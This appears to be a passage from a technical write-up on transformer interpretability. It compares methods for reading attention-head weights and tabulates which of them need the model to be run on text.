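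Both approaches make single channels readable but make the weight products less informative. With a sigmoid between $W_V$ and $P$, the product $P W_V$ no longer determines what a head writes. The sigmoid also removes the freedom to move an invertible matrix between $W_V$ and $P$, so a single value channel can have a fixed meaning. Gao and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each query, key and value vector, so neither product fully describes their heads.

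### Which methods need data

| Method | What the weights alone provide | What requires running the model on text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary basis and eigenvalue test | The full matrix and the copying score | Checking that the head behaves as predicted |
| Singular vectors | Directions and their strengths | Naming directions that don't correspond to words |
| Autoencoder features | Connections between features, once the dictionary exists | Training the dictionary, naming features and finding which connections matter |
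| Effectiveness and helpfulness | The virtual weights, once the transcoder exists | Training the transcoder and computing both scores |
| Weight-sparse models | A short list of connections | Finding the circuit for a task and naming its parts |
| Rules for single weights | Which weights are zero | Writing and testing the rules |
| Values between 0 and 1 | A fixed scale for each channel | Naming the channels |

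No method that uses weights alone could identify every interference weight, because whether a connection is useful depends on the text. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful only because that sequence never occurs in the training data. In a language where the sequence was common, the same weight could be one of the model's most useful.
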